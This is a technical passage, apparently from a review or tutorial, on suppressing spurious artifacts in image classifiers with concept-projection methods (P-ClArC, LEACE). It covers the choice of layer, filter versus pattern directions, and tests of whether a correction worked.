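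SpRAy's errors are probably not random, though. It groups images with similar heatmaps, so the mislabelled ones may share another feature, which then becomes part of the direction.

Labelling errors cannot explain all the results in the table. On asymmetric Squares, the labels were almost perfect, yet average group accuracy was only 76.2%, compared with 85.2% for the true labels. Delzer and Bender attribute the gap to how they chose the layer and the other settings.

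### Which layer to use

Anders and colleagues ran SpRAy on heatmaps from several depths of VGG-16 and found that simple artifacts separate best near the input and complex ones deeper in the network. The laptop pictures, which show the same rendered lid from the same angle, and a group of mountain bike pictures with a grey border both separated best at the pixels. "Swimming trunks", with its bare upper bodies in many poses, separated best at the fourth layer of the network's convolutional part.

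P-ClArC itself worked best somewhat deeper in the network. Of the three positions tested (the pixels, layer 4 and layer 10), layer 4 was best for the laptop lid, and layer 10 was best for upper bodies and for the heads of mannequins wearing stoles. A mannequin's head can appear anywhere in a picture, and later layers respond to it in much the same way wherever it is.

Layer 10 was also the best choice for the band-aids in the skin lesion images. At layer 4, the direction responded partly to the mole itself. A direction computed from the pixels did not work. Adding it to the images should have raised the average probability of the benign class, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.00.

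Delzer and Bender tested the rule more systematically with the true labels. They inserted the projection at 13 positions in a ResNet-18, from the pixels (0) to the averaging step just before the final layer (12), and tuned the other settings separately for each position. Squares, which has the simplest artifact, fitted the rule. In both versions, the best position was 1, directly after the first convolution.

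For CelebA Blond, the best position was 4 in the symmetric version and 6 in the asymmetric one, although it should have been near the end because gender is the most complex of the five features. The last positions were among the worst in both versions. Position 1 helped slightly in the asymmetric version but was the worst choice in the symmetric one, where it left the network less accurate than before the correction.

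Differences between the two studies may explain part of the conflict. Anders and colleagues' VGG-16 had learned from over a million photographs, while Delzer and Bender trained each ResNet-18 from scratch on a few hundred images, and its later layers may never have learned to represent gender and hair colour separately. If Delzer and Bender froze the layers before the projection during the further training, as they recommend, nearly the whole network was trainable at position 1 but only the final layer at position 12. An early position may therefore do well partly because more of the network can adapt.

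Bareeva and colleagues projected after the last convolutional layer in all three of their architectures. That layer is a reasonable starting point for a large pretrained network, but the CelebA results show that it can be a poor choice for a small network trained on little data.

### Why validation scores pointed to the wrong layer

The layer is usually chosen by trying several and keeping the one that does best on validation images. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, this method selected position 1, although position 6 did best on the much larger test set.

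The validation set had 200 images, only two of which belonged to the rare group. That group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and each of its two images changed the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. An image in the largest group, which had about 98, changed the average by about a quarter of a point. A correction that gets only 40% of the rare group right still has a 16% chance of classifying two randomly chosen members both correctly.

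Trying many settings makes such lucky results more likely to be selected. Besides the 13 positions, Delzer and Bender varied the class that supplied the examples, the type of direction and the way of summarising feature maps, which gives up to 156 combinations. When the labels came from SpRAy, some of the few rare validation images could also be in the wrong group.

The same problem occurred with Follicles, whose smallest group had more than two validation images. The configuration with the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test set, but changing only the type of direction, from the weights of a linear classifier to a pattern direction, would have given 81.1%.

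### An order of steps with few labelled images

These results suggest the following order for someone who has only a few labelled images:

1. Choose a class that contains the artifact in some images but not in others. Use SpRAy to find candidates if the artifact is rare, and then check every candidate by eye. For the watermark, this would have meant looking at 30 faces to find six correct ones, which is much less work than looking at all 500.
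2. Before computing anything, set some images aside for validation. Include any that show the artifact in a class where it is rare, because the uncorrected model is most likely to fail on these.
3. If the artifact can be cut out, paste it into clean images of the chosen class and use these pairs to compute v and z. Otherwise, use the hand-checked images, and pick clean ones that resemble the artifact images in other respects.
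4. Paste the artifact into held-out clean images of every class as well. With 100 such images in a group, the standard error of its accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, compared with up to 35 for two images. Keep the real examples as a final check, because a pasted artifact may not look quite like a real one.
5. Try a few layers spread over the whole network, and keep the other settings fixed. Computing a pattern direction took Delzer and Bender only seconds, so the main reason to limit the search is that each extra setting is another chance for a lucky score.
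6. Compare the accuracy of each group, not just the average, and reject any layer that makes the worst group worse. If the remaining layers differ by only one or two images, prefer the one where held-out clean images vary least along v, relative to the distance between the artifact and clean groups.

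## Choosing the direction to project along

After choosing the example images and the layer, the user computes a single vector v from the two sets of activations. One method trains a classifier to tell the sets apart and uses its weights as v. The other subtracts the average of one set from the average of the other. These methods can give very different directions from the same images, and the direction that better detects the artifact is often worse to project along.

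### Filter and pattern directions

A filter direction comes from a linear classifier that separates artifact images from clean ones. The classifier gives an image the score wᵀa + b, and w, scaled to length one, serves as v. The usual choice is a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, but lasso, logistic and ridge regression also work. Ridge regression is the easiest to write down. If tᵢ is the label of image i and aᵢ its activations, it finds the w and b that minimise

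Σᵢ (tᵢ − wᵀaᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the penalty on large weights.

A pattern direction reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the label from all the activations together, it predicts each activation separately from the label. The solution is

p = cov(a, t) / var(t)

which has one entry per activation: the covariance of that activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label.

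With yes/no labels, p is the difference between μ⁺, the mean activation of the artifact images, and μ⁻, the mean activation of the clean images. Suppose a share ρ of the images has the artifact and the label 1, and the rest have the label 0. The covariance between the activations and the labels is then ρ(1 − ρ)(μ⁺ − μ⁻), and the variance of the labels is ρ(1 − ρ). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives p = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Labels of +1 and −1 give half this vector, which points the same way. Scaling p to length one gives v.

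### Why a good detector can give a poor direction

Suppose a layer has two neurons. One responds to the artifact and also to something else, such as the redness of the skin, while the other responds only to redness:

a₁ = artifact + noise

a₂ = noise

"Noise" here means any variation not caused by the artifact, so it may well be useful to the model head. Subtracting a₂ from a₁ gives the artifact exactly, so (1, −1) is the best filter. The second neuron does not respond to the artifact, but it gets a large weight because it cancels the noise in the first. The artifact moves activations along (1, 0), which is also the pattern direction if the noise has the same average in both groups.

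Suppose the artifact adds 4 to the first coordinate and the clean images have mean (0, 0). An image with a noise value of 1 lies at (1, 1) without the artifact and at (5, 1) with it. Projecting along the filter leaves (1, 1) where it is and moves (5, 1) to (3, 3). The two versions still differ by (2, 2), a shift about 71% as long as the original. A clean image with a noise value of 3 also lies at (3, 3), so the artifact now has the same effect on the model head as extra redness.

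Projecting along the pattern moves both versions to (0, 1), so the artifact no longer has any effect. But the clean version loses the redness it carried in a₁. Redness is still available to the model head in a₂, but if the head's weights rely on a₁ for redness, the prediction for the clean image changes. Projecting along the filter avoids this harm because clean images do not vary along it. If projecting along a filter leaves accuracy on clean images unchanged, the projection may therefore have done very little.

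Pahde and colleagues took the distinction from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues on interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* uses two connections in a brain scan to illustrate the problem. One measures a person's test score minus the effect of head motion, and the other measures only head motion. Adding them with equal weights predicts the score perfectly, although the second connection is unrelated to the score.

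For any number of activations, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the least-squares filter as

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

up to its length, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the vector away from directions in which the activations vary a lot. If the activations are uncorrelated and all vary equally, the filter and the pattern coincide. Ridge regression in effect adds a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ before inverting it, so its filter approaches the pattern as λ grows. The direction then depends on a setting that users normally tune for a different purpose, namely to separate the groups.

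The formula also works in reverse. Someone who has only a trained classifier and a set of activations can multiply the weights by Σ, a step that *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* calls the Haufe transformation. In the two-neuron example, this turns (1, −1) back into a multiple of (1, 0).

Pahde and colleagues analyse two situations in which filters go wrong, one of which is when activations have different scales. They prove that, in logistic regression without a penalty, multiplying an activation by some factor divides its weight by that factor. If the artifact acts along the first activation and the filter is (1, 0.2), the cosine of the angle between the artifact's direction and the filter is 0.98. Measuring the first activation in units ten times smaller multiplies its values by ten and changes the filter to (0.1, 0.2), which lowers the cosine to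 0.45. The pattern does not have this problem because its entry grows by the same factor as the activation. In VGG-16, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, the filters deviated most from the artifact's true effect in the activations with the highest variance, while the patterns showed no such trend.

The other situation is noise shared between neurons, as in the redness example. Pahde and colleagues add independent noise with variance σ² to each neuron and shared noise with variance 1 along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). The weights with the least noise are then

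(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

With τ at 45° and no independent noise, this gives (1, −1), as above. If σ² is 0.5, it gives (1, −0.5), which is closer to the artifact's direction but still leaves 45% of the shift. The filter is correct only if the shared noise is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the artifact's direction.

### How much of the shift remains

Let d be the direction in which the artifact moves an image's activations, scaled to length one. Projecting along v leaves d − v(vᵀd), and the squared length of this vector is 1 − (vᵀd)². Since vᵀd is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, the share of the shift that remains is

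√(1 − cos²)

This share falls slowly at first as the cosine rises. A cosine of 0.5 leaves 87% of the shift, and only a cosine above 0.995 leaves less than 10%.

Bareeva and colleagues measured these cosines for four artifacts. They added each artifact to many images, calculated the cosine between v and the resulting change in each image's activations, and averaged the results. The green box comes from the rendered birds, and the other three artifacts come from the ISIC skin images. "Generated" means the direction came from pairs of images with and without the artifact, and "dataset" means it came from existing images.

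| Artifact | Network | Pattern, generated | Pattern, dataset | Filter, generated | Filter, dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | ResNet-18 | 0.824 | 0.563 | 0.101 | 0.042 |
| Green box | VGG-16 | 0.779 | 0.345 | 0.132 | 0.119 |
| Green box | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.859 | 0.854 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| Reflection | ResNet-18 | 0.617 | 0.469 | 0.343 | 0.328 |
| Reflection | VGG-16 | 0.919 | 0.885 | 0.180 | 0.430 |
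| Reflection | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.655 | 0.332 | 0.093 | 0.424 |
| Band-aid | ResNet-18 | 0.406 | 0.166 | 0.215 | 0.156 |
| Band-aid | VGG-16 | 0.588 | 0.482 | 0.132 | 0.235 |
| Band-aid | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.454 | −0.077 | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| Skin marker | ResNet-18 | 0.406 | 0.193 | 0.166 | 0.089 |
| Skin marker | VGG-16 | 0.608 | 0.443 | 0.128 | 0.121 |
| Skin marker | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.440 | −0.012 | 0.088 | 0.056 |

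For the green box in ResNet-18, projecting along the filter (cosine 0.101) would leave about 99% of the shift, while projecting along the pattern (cosine 0.824) would leave about 57%. These figures are upper limits on the average remaining share because the cosines are averages over images. Even the highest cosine in the table, 0.919 for reflections in VGG-16, corresponds to as much as 39% of the shift remaining.

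With generated pairs, the pattern is the average of the individual shifts, so projecting along it removes the average shift completely. The remaining shift differs from image to image, for example because the box hides the beak in one picture and part of the background in another, so no single direction could remove all of it. The cosine for generated pairs is therefore close to the best any single direction can reach, which makes it a useful benchmark for directions computed from dataset images. For the green box in VGG-16, the cosine drops from 0.779 with generated pairs to 0.345 with dataset images.

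The pattern beat the filter in all 12 comparisons with generated pairs and in 9 of the 12 with dataset images. The three exceptions are the skin artifacts in EfficientNet-B0, where the patterns for band-aids and skin markers have cosines close to zero. Projecting along these patterns would leave nearly all of the shift and remove something else.

Bareeva and colleagues do not explain these failures. The choice of clean images may be one cause. Their description of the dataset examples does not restrict these images to the artifact's class, so the patterns may mostly represent the difference between the classes. The measurement may also contribute, because it uses pasted band-aids, and real ones may affect EfficientNet-B0 differently.

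Chance matters as well, because a layer has many activations and the noise in each adds to the error. Suppose m activations vary independently with standard deviation σ, the artifact shifts the mean by a distance D, and there are n images in each group. The expected cosine is then roughly

D / √(D² + 2mσ²/n)

For 512 activations and a shift of 5σ, 30 images per group give a cosine of about 0.65, and 300 images give about 0.94. Generated pairs need fewer images because most of the variation cancels within each pair.

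### The experiments by Pahde and colleagues

The most extensive comparison of the two kinds of direction is the one Pahde and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025. They fine-tuned networks with eight architectures, from VGG-16 to a vision transformer, and built three datasets in which they controlled the concept:

- Skin lesions: they wrote a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, which has 25,331 images in eight classes.
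- Bone age: they sorted 12,611 X-rays of hands into five age groups and brightened 20% of the images in one group.
- FunnyBirds: they rendered ten classes of birds, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose all other parts at random.

The experiments also used the band-aids, rulers and skin markers that occur naturally in ISIC2019. For each concept, they compared the pattern with filters from lasso, logistic and ridge regression and from an SVM.

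The three controlled datasets made it possible to produce the same image with and without the concept and measure the cosine between each estimated direction and the true change, as Bareeva and colleagues later did. The pattern matched the true change better than the SVM filter at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 in all three datasets. The filter separated the two groups of images better, as the theory predicts, which is why a filter suits the artifact detector in R-ClArC even when a pattern supplies the projection direction.

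Rescaling the activations before training brought the filters closer to the true direction, but not as close as the pattern. The pattern was also more robust when Pahde and colleagues reduced the number of artifact images or labelled some clean images as artifact images. They also tried CRAFT, which finds concept directions without labels. Its best direction for the timestamp was better than the SVM filter but worse than the pattern, and someone would still have to recognise that direction among all the ones CRAFT found.

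One way to see what a direction represents is to look at the neurons with the largest entries in it. For the timestamp, the main neurons in the pattern direction responded to the timestamp, while those in the filter direction also included neurons that responded to unrelated features.

A wrong direction also distorts measurements of how much a network uses a concept. In FunnyBirds, each class has only one valid feature, so a small step along that feature's direction should consistently change the class score. VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 showed this dependence fully when measured with patterns, but only partly with filters. ResNet-18 showed it fully with both.

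Pahde and colleagues then corrected the networks, but only with RR-ClArC, which trains the network further instead of projecting. The table gives the percentage accuracy on poisoned test sets for the uncorrected model, the model corrected with the best of the four filters, and the model corrected with the pattern.

| Network, corrected with RR-ClArC | Timestamp | Brightness | Band-aid |
|---|---|---|---|
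| VGG-16 | 28 / 37 / 69 | 50 / 70 / 75 | 75 / 78 / 79 |
| ResNet-50 | 51 / 69 / 71 | 48 / 55 / 59 | 82 / 83 / 83 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55 / 67 / 72 | 46 / 75 / 75 | 83 / 83 / 83 |
| Vision transformer | 67 / 72 / 73 | 38 / 62 / 61 | 82 / 82 / 82 |

The pattern's advantage is very large for the timestamp in VGG-16 and small or absent in most other cases. For the timestamp, RR-ClArC with the pattern also reduced artifact relevance from 62% to 26%, compared with 54% for the best filter, and lowered accuracy on clean images by only two points. For brightness in VGG-16, the SVM filter came within five points of the pattern's accuracy on poisoned images but lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 69%, while the pattern left it at 78%. For band-aids, all the directions gave similar accuracy. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the small effect of band-aids on ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, where they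 lowered accuracy by only five points before any correction.

These results do not carry over directly to P-ClArC, because RR-ClArC trains the network to use the remaining information in a new way, whereas P-ClArC leaves the model head unchanged. In the two-neuron example, further training could make the head detect redness from a₂ instead of a₁. With P-ClArC, the head loses whatever information it previously got from a₁.

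Delzer and Bender's evidence is closer to P-ClArC, although their results include some further training. They tried both filters and patterns, and patterns did better most of the time, including on Follicles, where a pattern would have beaten the selected filter by 4.5 points. This result and the measured cosines make the pattern the better default for projection, as long as both groups of example images come from the same class.

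### Using both directions: LEACE

The filter measures how much of the artifact an image contains, and the pattern gives the direction in which the artifact moved it. A projection can use both by subtracting the measured amount along the pattern. In the example with two neurons, the filter (1, −1) gives an artifact of 5 − 1 = 4 for the image at (5, 1). Subtracting 4 along the pattern (1, 0) gives (1, 1), where the image would be without the artifact. For a clean image, the filter gives 0, so the projection changes nothing.

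This is essentially what least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does, a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, projects out the artifact direction there, and then undoes the rescaling. For a single yes/no artifact, these steps simplify to

h(a) = a − p wᵀ(a − μ) / (wᵀp), with w = Σ⁻¹p

where p is the pattern and μ is the mean activation of all the images. Mathematicians call this an oblique projection, because it moves points onto a flat surface at an angle instead of by the shortest route. If w equals p, the formula has the same form as P-ClArC's with a pattern direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a concept by projecting along the difference of means is a special case of LEACE, for activations with a mean of zero and the identity matrix as their covariance.

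Both methods make the smallest possible change, but under different conditions. P-ClArC requires every image to have the same position along v and minimises the change to each image. LEACE requires the label to have zero covariance with every activation and minimises the average squared change over all images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls the resulting guarantee linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the artifact from the new activations with a lower average loss than one that gives every image the same answer.

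P-ClArC also gives this guarantee when v is the exact pattern. Zero covariance with a yes/no label means that both groups have the same mean. The whole difference between the means lies along the pattern, so projecting along it makes them equal. P-ClArC with a pattern therefore removes the same linear information as LEACE but disturbs the clean images more. Projecting along a filter only disables that one classifier, and another linear classifier can still detect the artifact from the remaining difference between the means.

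When LEACE replaces P-ClArC with the overall mean μ as its reference point, both groups end up at μ, so clean images move part of the way towards the artifact images. Replacing μ with the clean mean z avoids this. The change adds the same vector to every image, so the covariance with the label stays at zero.

Σ is a more serious obstacle. It has about 131,000 distinct entries for 512 pooled channels, and about five billion for the 100,352 activations of VGG-16's last convolution. When there are fewer images than activations, the least-squares filter can fit the example labels perfectly using chance differences, and it then underestimates the artifact in new images. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ reduces this problem and moves the method back towards P-ClArC with a pattern. Bareeva and colleagues mention that LEACE could also run conditionally, but they tested only P-ClArC.

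The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A model head with several layers can still distinguish two groups with equal means by differences in their spread or shape. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even when the means are equal, a linear score can rank artifact images above clean ones more often than chance.

A guarantee that holds for all images together also may not hold within each class. Suppose an artifact raises an activation by 1 in one class and lowers it by 1 in another of the same size, and is equally common in both. The overall mean activation is then the same with and without the artifact, so LEACE changes nothing, although the artifact is easy to detect from the activation within either class. When P-ClArC's examples come from one class, it equalises the means only for that class, so they may still differ across all images together.

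Fitting LEACE on all classes also removes class information if the artifact and the class are correlated. A later method, SPLINCE, addresses this. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), its transformation must reduce the covariance between the activations and the artifact to zero and leave the covariance between the activations and the class label unchanged.

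This becomes difficult when the correlation is very strong. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, the artifact occurs in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. If the artifact and the class shift activations equally far in perpendicular directions, the cosine between their covariance vectors is 0.999. To remove one vector and keep the other, SPLINCE would have to stretch the small difference between them by a factor of about 25, along with any noise in that direction. Taking the examples from one class avoids the problem.

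LEACE also has an "oracle" version for when the user knows each image's label at inference. It subtracts the pattern multiplied by the difference between the image's label and the average label, so it needs neither a filter nor Σ.

### Newer ways to estimate the direction

Recent work mostly tries to remove other features from the direction. Both filters and patterns are computed for one concept at a time. If two concepts often occur together, as collars and uncovered ears did in the photographs of men, each pattern contains part of the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts a whole set of patterns together to separate the correlated ones. This requires labels for the other concepts too, so the user must already suspect which features are mixed in.

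*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) presents a method that learns two directions for each concept in a vision network, and an oblique projection needs both. The decoding direction detects the concept, as a filter does, and the encoding direction describes how the concept changes the activations, as a pattern does.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), which deals with language models, suggests a small change for users with generated pairs. It scales the difference within each pair to length one before summing, so that a few pairs with very large shifts don't dominate the direction, as they can in a plain average. With Euclidean lengths, the scaled sum is also the direction with the highest average cosine on those pairs, the measure that both Pahde and colleagues and Bareeva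 and colleagues used. However, projecting along this direction no longer removes the average shift exactly, so a higher average cosine does not guarantee a better correction.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) also studies language models and finds that a difference of means often mixes several topics. The paper splits it into several vectors, each with a more consistent meaning, but does not claim that every vector is interpretable. For an image classifier, such a split might separate a band-aid from the pale skin around it, so the user could project along the band-aid direction alone.

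A simpler check for any v is to sort the clean images by their position along it and look at the ones at the top. Bareeva and colleagues examined the pattern for reflections in ResNet-18 and found clean images with pale skin or white patches at the top. These features may matter for the diagnosis, and projecting along that direction would suppress them together with the reflections.

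## Testing whether the artifact has been suppressed

A correction should stop the artifact from affecting predictions without changing anything else. No single measure covers both, so the user has to run several tests, on images not used for training or for computing v and z. Running each test on the uncorrected model first is useful because a network that never relied on the artifact will appear unaffected by it even without correction.

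### Accuracy on clean images

The first check is whether the projection has damaged the model. Accuracy on the original test set does not show this, because the set mixes images with and without the artifact. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images show a band-aid, always beside a benign mole. The uncorrected model gets all 100 right, but would get only 85 right without the band-aid as a clue. If it also gets 720 of the other 900 right, its accuracy is 82%. A perfect correction lowers this to 80.5%, even though the model is no worse at recognising moles.

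The user should measure accuracy on the clean images separately. If the two assumptions behind P-ClArC held, the projection would not change any prediction for these images, so a fall in accuracy means the projection has removed something useful. Dreyer and colleagues expect entanglement to cause some loss of this kind.

Small losses are hard to judge from two accuracy figures. In one experiment on skin lesions, P-ClArC lowered VGG-16's clean accuracy from 76.2% to 75.1%, and each figure has a standard error of almost one point. Both figures come from the same images, though, so counting the changed predictions shows more clearly whether the loss is real. If b of n images go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by (c − b)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. With n = 2,500, b = 64 and c = 36, accuracy falls by 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.4,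 so the fall is probably real. With b = 228 and c = 200, the fall is the same but the standard error is 0.8, so it could be chance.

### Accuracy on a poisoned test set

Accuracy on a poisoned test set shows whether the artifact still changes predictions. It should be compared with clean accuracy, since the gap between the two can close because poisoned accuracy improves or because clean accuracy gets worse.

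Dreyer and colleagues trained VGG-16 on hand X-rays in which extra brightness was associated with one age group. The uncorrected model scored 78.8% on clean X-rays and 49.8% on brightened ones. P-ClArC raised accuracy on the brightened X-rays to 77.4% and left accuracy on the clean ones almost unchanged. They also trained ResNet-18 on skin images, with a text message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values as the artifact. P-ClArC reduced the gap between accuracy on clean and poisoned images from 25 points to less than one, mainly because clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 60.8%. Accuracy on the poisoned images rose only from 56.8% to 59.9%.

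Test images from the class associated with the artifact can inflate poisoned accuracy. A network that classifies every lesion with a band-aid as benign still gets all the benign ones right, so its poisoned accuracy rises with the share of benign images. Leaving that class out, or reporting each class separately, avoids this.

Adding the artifact also barely changes some images, so any network will look robust on them. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a black timestamp hardly shows on a dark background, and neither does extra brightness on an X-ray that is already bright.

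Shirt collars are hard to add convincingly, so the same researchers tested on photographs that already contained them. The clean and artifact images therefore show different people, so the gap between the two accuracies also reflects any other differences between the groups.

### Adding the artifact to the same image

Accuracy changes only when a prediction changes, so it can miss an artifact's remaining influence. Suppose a network scores a lesion 3 for melanoma and 1 for a benign mole, and a band-aid raises the benign score to 2.5. The network still predicts melanoma, but the same band-aid could change the prediction for a less clear-cut lesion.

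A more sensitive test runs the network on an image x and on x⁺, the same image with the artifact added, and computes

Δ(x) = g(x⁺) − g(x)

where g is the score of the artifact's class minus the score of the image's true class. (Images of the artifact's own class need another class for comparison.) Dreyer and colleagues picked their timestamp-sensitive classes by a similar comparison. Measuring Δ before and after a correction shows how much of the artifact's effect is left.

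The average of |Δ| is safer than the average of Δ, because an artifact can raise the score in some images and lower it in others, and these changes can cancel out. Dividing by the standard deviation of g over the clean images also helps, because a projection that shrinks all the scores to a tenth of their size shrinks Δ too, even though the artifact matters as much as before relative to everything else.

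Part of the change may be legitimate, since an added object can hide something the network needs. Pasting a plain patch of the same size in the same place gives a rough estimate of this part. A network that gives the same output for every image would also pass the test, which is one more reason to check clean accuracy first.

### Two tests that projection cannot fail

Concept sensitivity is a common measure of how much a network uses an artifact. It is ∇f(a)·v, the rate at which the output of the model head f changes as the activations a move along v. Dreyer and colleagues report its average size and the share of artifact images for which it is positive, where a share of 0.5 means no consistent effect.

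After an exact projection, this number is always zero. The head now receives h(a) instead of a. If u is the gradient of the head at h(a), the chain rule gives (I − v vᵀ)u as the gradient with respect to a. Its dot product with v is

uᵀ(I − v vᵀ)v = uᵀ(v − v) = 0

because vᵀv = 1. This holds for every v of length one, including a random vector that has nothing to do with the artifact. The share of positive values is then 0 instead of 0.5, which a user could misread as an artifact that always lowers the score. In practice, rounding errors may produce almost any share.

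Concept sensitivity can be misleading, as the earlier example with v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1) shows. Suppose the artifact moves activations by (5, 0), so v points partly in the wrong direction. Before the correction, the artifact raises the score by 10. The projection changes the weights to (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is 0, so the correction looks completely successful when judged by concept sensitivity. But the artifact still raises the score by 0.8 × 5 = 4.

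Dreyer and colleagues report nonzero values for P-ClArC. In the ResNet-18 with the hidden message, the average size rose slightly, from 0.0082 to 0.0088. They probably took the gradient after the projection, at the input of the head. That measures how the head would respond to a change along v, although the projection now removes such changes before they reach the head. For logistic regression, this measure equals wᵀv both before and after the correction, so it cannot show success either.

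The second test adds v to the activations, instead of adding the artifact to the image, and checks whether P-ClArC restores the predictions. It has the same flaw, since for any amount s

h(a + sv) = a + sv − v vᵀ(a + sv − z) = h(a)

The projection uses the same vector v as the test, so it removes whatever the test has added, whether or not v represents the artifact. The paper that introduced P-ClArC used this test and acknowledged that, for this reason, passing it is not sufficient to show that the artifact has been suppressed.

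Even the failed pixel direction for band-aids did well on this test. Adding it to the images lowered the average probability of the true class from 0.97 to 0.38, and P-ClArC raised that probability back to 0.83.

They therefore also checked whether adding v made the artifact's class more likely, and whether heatmaps for v highlighted the artifact. In an experiment with coloured digits, they repeated the projection with random vectors. On images to which they had added the colour, the computed directions improved accuracy, while the random ones reduced it considerably. A random vector is an easy control to add to any of the other tests.

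### Artifact relevance

Computing artifact relevance takes a heatmap and a mask. If Rᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, and Mᵢ is 1 for pixels of the artifact and 0 elsewhere, then

artifact relevance = Σᵢ |Rᵢ| Mᵢ / Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

The absolute values stop positive and negative attributions from cancelling out. They also hide the sign, so an artifact gets the same score whether it counts for a class or equally strongly against it.

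Exact masks are available when someone has added the artifact deliberately. For the natural artifacts in the ISIC images, Bareeva and colleagues made masks from the same heatmaps they used for pasting. They discarded heatmaps that highlighted unrelated regions and included every pixel above 0.3 in the mask. If a heatmap misses part of a band-aid, the attribution on that part counts as legitimate. For brightness or a colour cast, the mask would have to cover the whole image, so the share of relevance inside it would always be 100%.

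The target for the artifact's share of relevance is not zero, because a band-aid covering 15% of an image would receive 15% of the relevance if attributions were spread evenly.

Because relevance is a share, it can also stay the same when the artifact loses influence, for example if the attributions on the artifact and on the rest of the image both halve. Dreyer and colleagues found that P-ClArC raised ResNet-18's accuracy on timestamped ImageNet images from 52.9% to 61.7%, while the timestamp's relevance went from 13.4% to 13.5%.

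An artifact's relevance can fall while accuracy on images containing it also falls. Correcting a VGG-16 that used collars to predict hair colour reduced the collar's relevance from 13.6% to 4.3%, but accuracy on the photographs with collars fell from 82.8% to 60.8%. In a VGG-16 that Bareeva and colleagues trained to misclassify birds next to a green box, P-ClArC reduced the box's relevance from 22.7% to 11.8%, but accuracy on those birds fell from 27.3% to zero.

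A heatmap shows how much each part of the image contributed to the network's output, and that output may be wrong. Relevance by itself is therefore weak evidence that the artifact has been suppressed. It is most useful for finding an artifact and for explaining a result that the other tests have already established.

### Average and worst group accuracy

Overall accuracy weights each group by its size. In the symmetric datasets of Delzer and Bender, a network that relies entirely on the artifact gets the two large groups (49% of the images each) right and the two small ones (1% each) wrong. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but its average group accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

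These measures are only useful on images the network has not trained on. On the symmetric tissue samples, the uncorrected model classified every training image correctly, so even its worst group accuracy was 100%. On the test set, which had groups of equal size, its worst group accuracy was 9.2%. The network had memorised the few training images in the rare groups. Validation scores can also mislead when a group has only two images, as they did when the layer was chosen.

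Average and minimum group accuracy can lead to different judgments of the same correction. For blond hair in the asymmetric dataset, with the true labels, P-ClArC raised average group accuracy only from 76.2% to 77.1%, but worst group accuracy rose from 40.6% to 55.8%. The weakest group therefore gained at least 15 points, and the other three together lost at least 11. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the errors in each group are. Delzer and Bender selected their models by the average because they did not consider any group more important than another. A clinic might well prefer the minimum if the weakest group consisted of images of melanomas beside band-aids.

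Both measures require artifact labels for the test images and images in every group. If a group is empty, such as cancerous lesions beside coloured patches, someone has to create it by pasting patches into images of cancerous lesions. The number of groups also grows quickly, reaching 64 with eight classes and three artifacts that can occur together.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
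|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images collapses | v carries class information, v does not have length one, or z comes from the wrong images | How much clean images vary along v; the cosine between v and the differences between class means; whether vᵀv is 1 |
| Accuracy on artifact images does not move | v misses most of the artifact's effect, the projection is not running, or the network never relied on the artifact | The cosine between v and the shift in new pairs of images; whether vᵀh(a) equals vᵀz; Δ for the uncorrected model |
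| Artifact relevance falls, but accuracy on artifact images does not rise | The projection has also removed useful features, or the network never learned any | Clean accuracy for each class |
| All predictions become one class | The projection has moved most images across a decision boundary, perhaps because it removes too many directions at once | The number of predictions for each class; the result of suppressing one artifact at a time |

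An artifact's direction can have a high cosine with the average direction of a class that never contained the artifact in training. Bareeva and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B0 on ten classes of birds, with ten background objects as artifacts. For one such pair of object and class, the cosine was 0.90.

The last symptom is easy to miss in published results, because a network that always predicts the most common class can have a respectable accuracy. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all K classes, reveals the problem. The F1 score of a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's images that the network assigns to it.

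Suppose a network names the same class for every image, and that class makes up a share p of the test set. Its accuracy is p. For that class, precision is p and recall is 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For every other class, F1 is 0. The macro-F1 is therefore

2p / ((1 + p)K)

An accuracy of 51.5% over eight classes gives a macro-F1 of 8.5%, and Bareeva and colleagues report both figures for one network after P-ClArC.

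The check works only if the test set contains several classes. If all the images belong to one class and the network classifies a fraction p of them correctly, precision for that class is 1 and recall is p. F1 is then 2p/(1 + p), no matter which wrong classes the network predicts for the rest. A set of artifact images often comes from a single class, so the user should apply the formula to the clean images or count how often the network predicts each class.

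## What permanent projection achieves compared with retraining

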